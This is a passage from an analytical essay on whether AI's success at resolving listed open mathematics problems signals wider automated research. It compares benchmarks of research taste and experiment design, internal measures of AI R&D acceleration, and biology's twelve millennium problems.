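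Three models have scores on both those conjectures and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, and they rank in the same order on both. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent on the freelance projects, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. Their scores on the conjectures were closer together, with Fable 5 only a few points ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 slightly behind both. This would fit a pattern in which the solve rate on easy open problems rises first and is already leveling off when other work begins to improve, but three models are far too few to establish it.

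The earlier part of the curve is missing because all the models tried on the conjectures came out in 2026, after Tier 4 scores had already tripled. Running o4-mini and GPT-5 on the same 492 conjectures would cost at most $24,600 each at $50 per attempt, and neither model could have read solutions that appeared after its training. If they resolved 5 or 10 percent, tracking a list of open problems could have given a warning in the summer of 2025, months before anyone started counting solutions.

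## Does solving listed problems predict automated research?

A warning based on 492 conjectures about integer sequences would matter outside mathematics only if an AI that can settle conjectures is also getting closer to doing other research. Besides proving things, researchers choose questions, design experiments, wait for results and decide what they mean. The rate at which AI resolves conjectures doesn't directly measure any of these other tasks.

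### Why an open problem resembles research

A high score on an ordinary benchmark shows that a model can find answers people already know. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that open problems test whether AI can advance the frontier of a field, which is what people ultimately want to know. Like a researcher, a model working on an open problem has no complete solution to copy, and nobody can tell it which approach will work or even whether the conjecture is true.

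Hard problems also take sustained work. GPT-6 Astra spent 41 hours on its proof of Erdős problem 571, and one of its disproofs of problem 1 took 84 hours. Over that long, a model has to recognize when an approach is failing, keep track of partial results and choose what to try next. Almost any research project needs these skills, which is the main reason to expect success on open problems to carry over to other work.

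Within mathematics, a solution to one of Bloom's 68 conjectures is already a research result, so no inference is needed. Some experts also recognize their own way of working in the proofs. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October release. One of them, Roman Sauer, found his favorite trick, replacing a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he wrote "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Much research, in mathematics and elsewhere, is done by moving a method from one subject to another.

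### The work that comes before the list

Before a problem is listed, somebody has to notice the question, decide it is worth asking and state it precisely enough to have a definite answer. Henry Wilton, another contributor to the collection, calls open problems a resource that mathematicians developed over decades or centuries. A figure such as $10,000 per resolution does not include that work. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that people celebrated Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems.

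They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to formulate the crucial lemmas than to prove them. (A lemma is a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one.) For Litt, the main task is to find "the most basic situation in which our understanding fails", and solving problems is secondary. A resolution rate can't measure success at this task because there is no statement yet for an AI to prove or for Lean to check.

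In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem from one of his old preprints that he considers his second-best result, although it was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions became the "magic ingredient" in his resolution of the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field. A catalogue of open problems would have recorded that resolution but not the definitions. Bessis thinks the definitions took a much better mathematician than the proof did.

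His essay opens with a remark by Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By that standard, a correct proof that nobody understands is unfinished. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers, passed every check in Lean but doesn't show how large the sets have to be. The model built the sets from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, and found that more natural. He and Adamczewski write that nobody has yet properly "digested" the five proofs from their tests, although the problems already count as resolved.

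### A lemma that the model had to find

Litt's distinction is less sharp inside a long proof, because a model that proves a hard conjecture usually has to find lemmas along the way. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem 548, is a small example. GPT-6 Astra had to show that if a graph on n points lacks some tree T on k points, a certain count N is at most (k − 2)n!. It proved a more general inequality, which holds whether or not the graph contains the tree:

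N ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!

Here N is the number of ways to list the n points in order and mark a later point that has a line to the first. C(T) is the number of those ways in which the points up to the marked one contain a copy of T rooted at the first point. If the graph lacks T, then C(T) is zero and the bound follows. Including C(T) lets the proof build up the tree step by step, since the graph may well contain the smaller trees along the way. For a tree of two points, C(T) equals N and the inequality is trivial. The conjecture doesn't mention C(T), so the model had to find the lemma as well as prove it.

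Bessis's story also supports both sides. He used a new definition to resolve the K(π,1) conjecture, so solving a conjecture can be a test of theory-building if it requires a new theory. But nobody knows in advance which conjectures do. When a person solved a famous problem, colleagues could reasonably assume that the solver had other research skills too, because people need years of broad training to get that far. An AI system may get there by trying more combinations of known methods than any person could, which would make the solution weaker evidence of those other skills.

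Sauer warns against relying too much on this argument. He thinks mathematicians' role will keep shrinking if they retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities. People can test whether AI can choose good questions, and the answer may change as quickly as it did for proofs.

### Can AI choose good questions?

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, one of the most direct tests, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. As examples, the models saw summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

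GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but almost all the models released since January 2026 produced better designs than he did. The graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions, which fits the objection that AI is better at answering questions than at choosing them. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts can't agree on what makes a question good, a model has no clear target to learn from, and a low score is hard to interpret.

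Agreement is higher when researchers talk first. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their scores, and estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, a little over a third of the way from guessing, at 50 percent, to human agreement. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model probably did better than guessing.

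*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the literature as it stood in 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind in concrete approaches. This seems to contradict the political science result, where the models' designs were better than their questions. But models score well on IdeaTaste by predicting what people did, so a model that proposed a better method than the one people chose would lose points. Somebody would have to carry out the research to find out whether an AI's questions lead to discoveries.

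### Measures of AI research inside the companies

Forecasters care most about research on AI itself, because AI that speeds up its own development could make other advances happen sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. The figures below are from a news report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

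| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied even more by kind of task than by date. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. That 54-point gap is more than twice the improvement between March and October on the shorter tasks. The trend also depends on which tasks OpenAI's researchers choose to delegate. The rates understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks to avoid.

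A second measure is how fast a company's models are improving. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main result. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

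Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the faster progress probably relies partly on the same skills that resolve conjectures.

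To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve because of better algorithms and more computing for training. If training computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the models to improve twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, then

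pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing for experiments).

If computing for experiments stays the same, doubling or tripling the pace of research requires four to nine times the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labor, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

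This simple model also suggests why mathematics could move so suddenly. Proofs don't require experiments, so ten times the labor could produce up to ten times as many proofs. In AI research, the same increase would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √10, or about three. Counting solved problems can therefore overstate the speedup in fields that need experiments, even if AI is as good at the thinking in those fields as it is in mathematics.

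### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, separately from the rest of AI research. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model taking the test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The test ends when the test-taker has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Because Claude writes the code for every test-taker, a model can't make up for badly chosen experiments by writing better code.

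The human standard was demanding. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used only the best human attempt at each task. A model's main score is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed to reach the same score.

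Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, or 16-fold a year. Before that, it doubled every 14 months, or 1.8-fold a year.

Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results isn't improving any faster than before. If you ignore how much chip time they use, models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the research problems themselves and made them easy to check, with quick feedback, so TasteVal leaves out the same part of research as a catalogue of open problems does.

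### Did these measures rise with open problems?

| Change | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models start improving faster | October 2025 | November 2026 |
| TasteVal multipliers start rising faster | December 2025 | October 2026 |
| First accepted new AI solution to an Erdős problem | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| AI research designs overtake Snyder's | January 2026 onwards | November 2026 |
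| OpenAI's agents double their success rate on short research tasks | March to October 2026 | November 2026 |

The first four changes happened within about three months of one another. TasteVal's faster trend begins with GPT-5.2, the model that Barreto and Price used to solve problem 728. If METR's dates are right, though, Anthropic's progress sped up about three months before anyone solved that problem. On this evidence, solved problems and AI's contribution to AI research rise at about the same time, and neither clearly rises first.

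Solutions to listed problems had the advantage of being public. Anyone could read the solution to problem 728 within days, whereas outsiders waited ten months or more to learn about the changes in TasteVal and at Anthropic. For a forecaster outside the companies, getting evidence sooner can be as useful as having an indicator that changes earlier.

The dates can't show that getting better at mathematics makes a model better at research, because the same few general-purpose models account for every row. Comparing individual models is more informative. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, yet its multiplier on TasteVal was 1.68 (95 percent range 0.76 to 3.81), so it was probably at least as efficient as the best experts at choosing experiments. A model's first score above zero on such a hard list would therefore come too late to serve as the first warning of automated AI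 research.

### When testing takes longer than thinking

Mathematicians can check a computer-written proof immediately and at almost no cost. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. An AI that produces thousands of candidate answers is much less useful if a laboratory can test only a few of them.

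A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose thinking takes a share s of a project's time, AI makes the thinking k times faster, and testing takes as long as before. Then

speed-up of the whole project = 1/(1 − s + s/k).

With AI that makes the thinking ten times faster, three invented projects would speed up by very different amounts.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up of the whole project |
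|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.1 |

Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed of the second project. The rate at which listed mathematics problems are solved might therefore rise severalfold while the same AI barely sped up a field where researchers spend most of their time on experiments.

As AI speeds up the thinking in research, testing becomes the bottleneck, and choosing the right test matters more. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks made from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an AI agent sees what the laboratory knew at one point and has to choose the next step. *LabBench* grades the answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely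 chose the right next one. They did better after a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not applied it.

Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal, so its weaker result on LabBench suggests that skill at choosing experiments in AI research carries over only partly to the laboratory. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because LabBench measures agreement with the laboratory's decision, which may not have been the best available.

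### Twelve problems for biology

Edison Scientific and FutureHouse's *The Millennium Problems for Biology* lists twelve goals with detailed conditions for success. One is to freeze live mice for at least 24 hours and revive more than 99 percent of them without permanent harm. Another is to regrow a mouse's amputated limb so well that observers can't tell which limb is new. A third is to make a version of Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, that is as fast as the one in maize and as selective as the one in one species of red alga.

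Solutions to these problems will probably come later than those in mathematics because reasoning cannot replace the experiments. OpenAI tried about 4,000 mathematical problems within weeks, but nobody can run experiments on freezing mice or regrowing limbs that quickly. When solutions come, AI may not be the main cause. *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, describes biology as largely driven by technology. Tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR suddenly let biologists observe and manipulate things that had been out of reach. A run of solved problems could therefore follow from a new instrument even if AI had not improved. Auffinger also finds that biologists often keep discoveries to themselves until the work is complete, which would make failed attempts even harder to count than in mathematics.

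Another difference is that an AI can settle a conjecture by disproving it, whereas showing that one of these goals is impossible would not complete it, so some may stay on the list forever. Success also has to be shown statistically. To be 95 percent confident that more than 99 percent of mice survive freezing, for example, you would have to revive about 300 without a death. Because the list has only twelve problems, the first success would raise the share solved from zero to 8 percent. However, an AI that planned and ran the experiments behind even one of these solutions would have done far more of a researcher's job than one that proved a listed conjecture.

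The eighth of the twelve problems, designing enzymes that cut proteins at chosen places, may be the most useful for forecasting. The judges register 20 target sites in advance. The designs are due within 24 hours, and no laboratory work is allowed before the evaluation except to make the enzymes. More than 80 percent must work, so at least 17 of the 20. This test is strict, because a method with a true success rate of 80 percent would pass only 41 percent of the time. But each round would also produce a success rate out of 20, so forecasters could see a rise from three working enzymes to nine long before anyone solved the problem.
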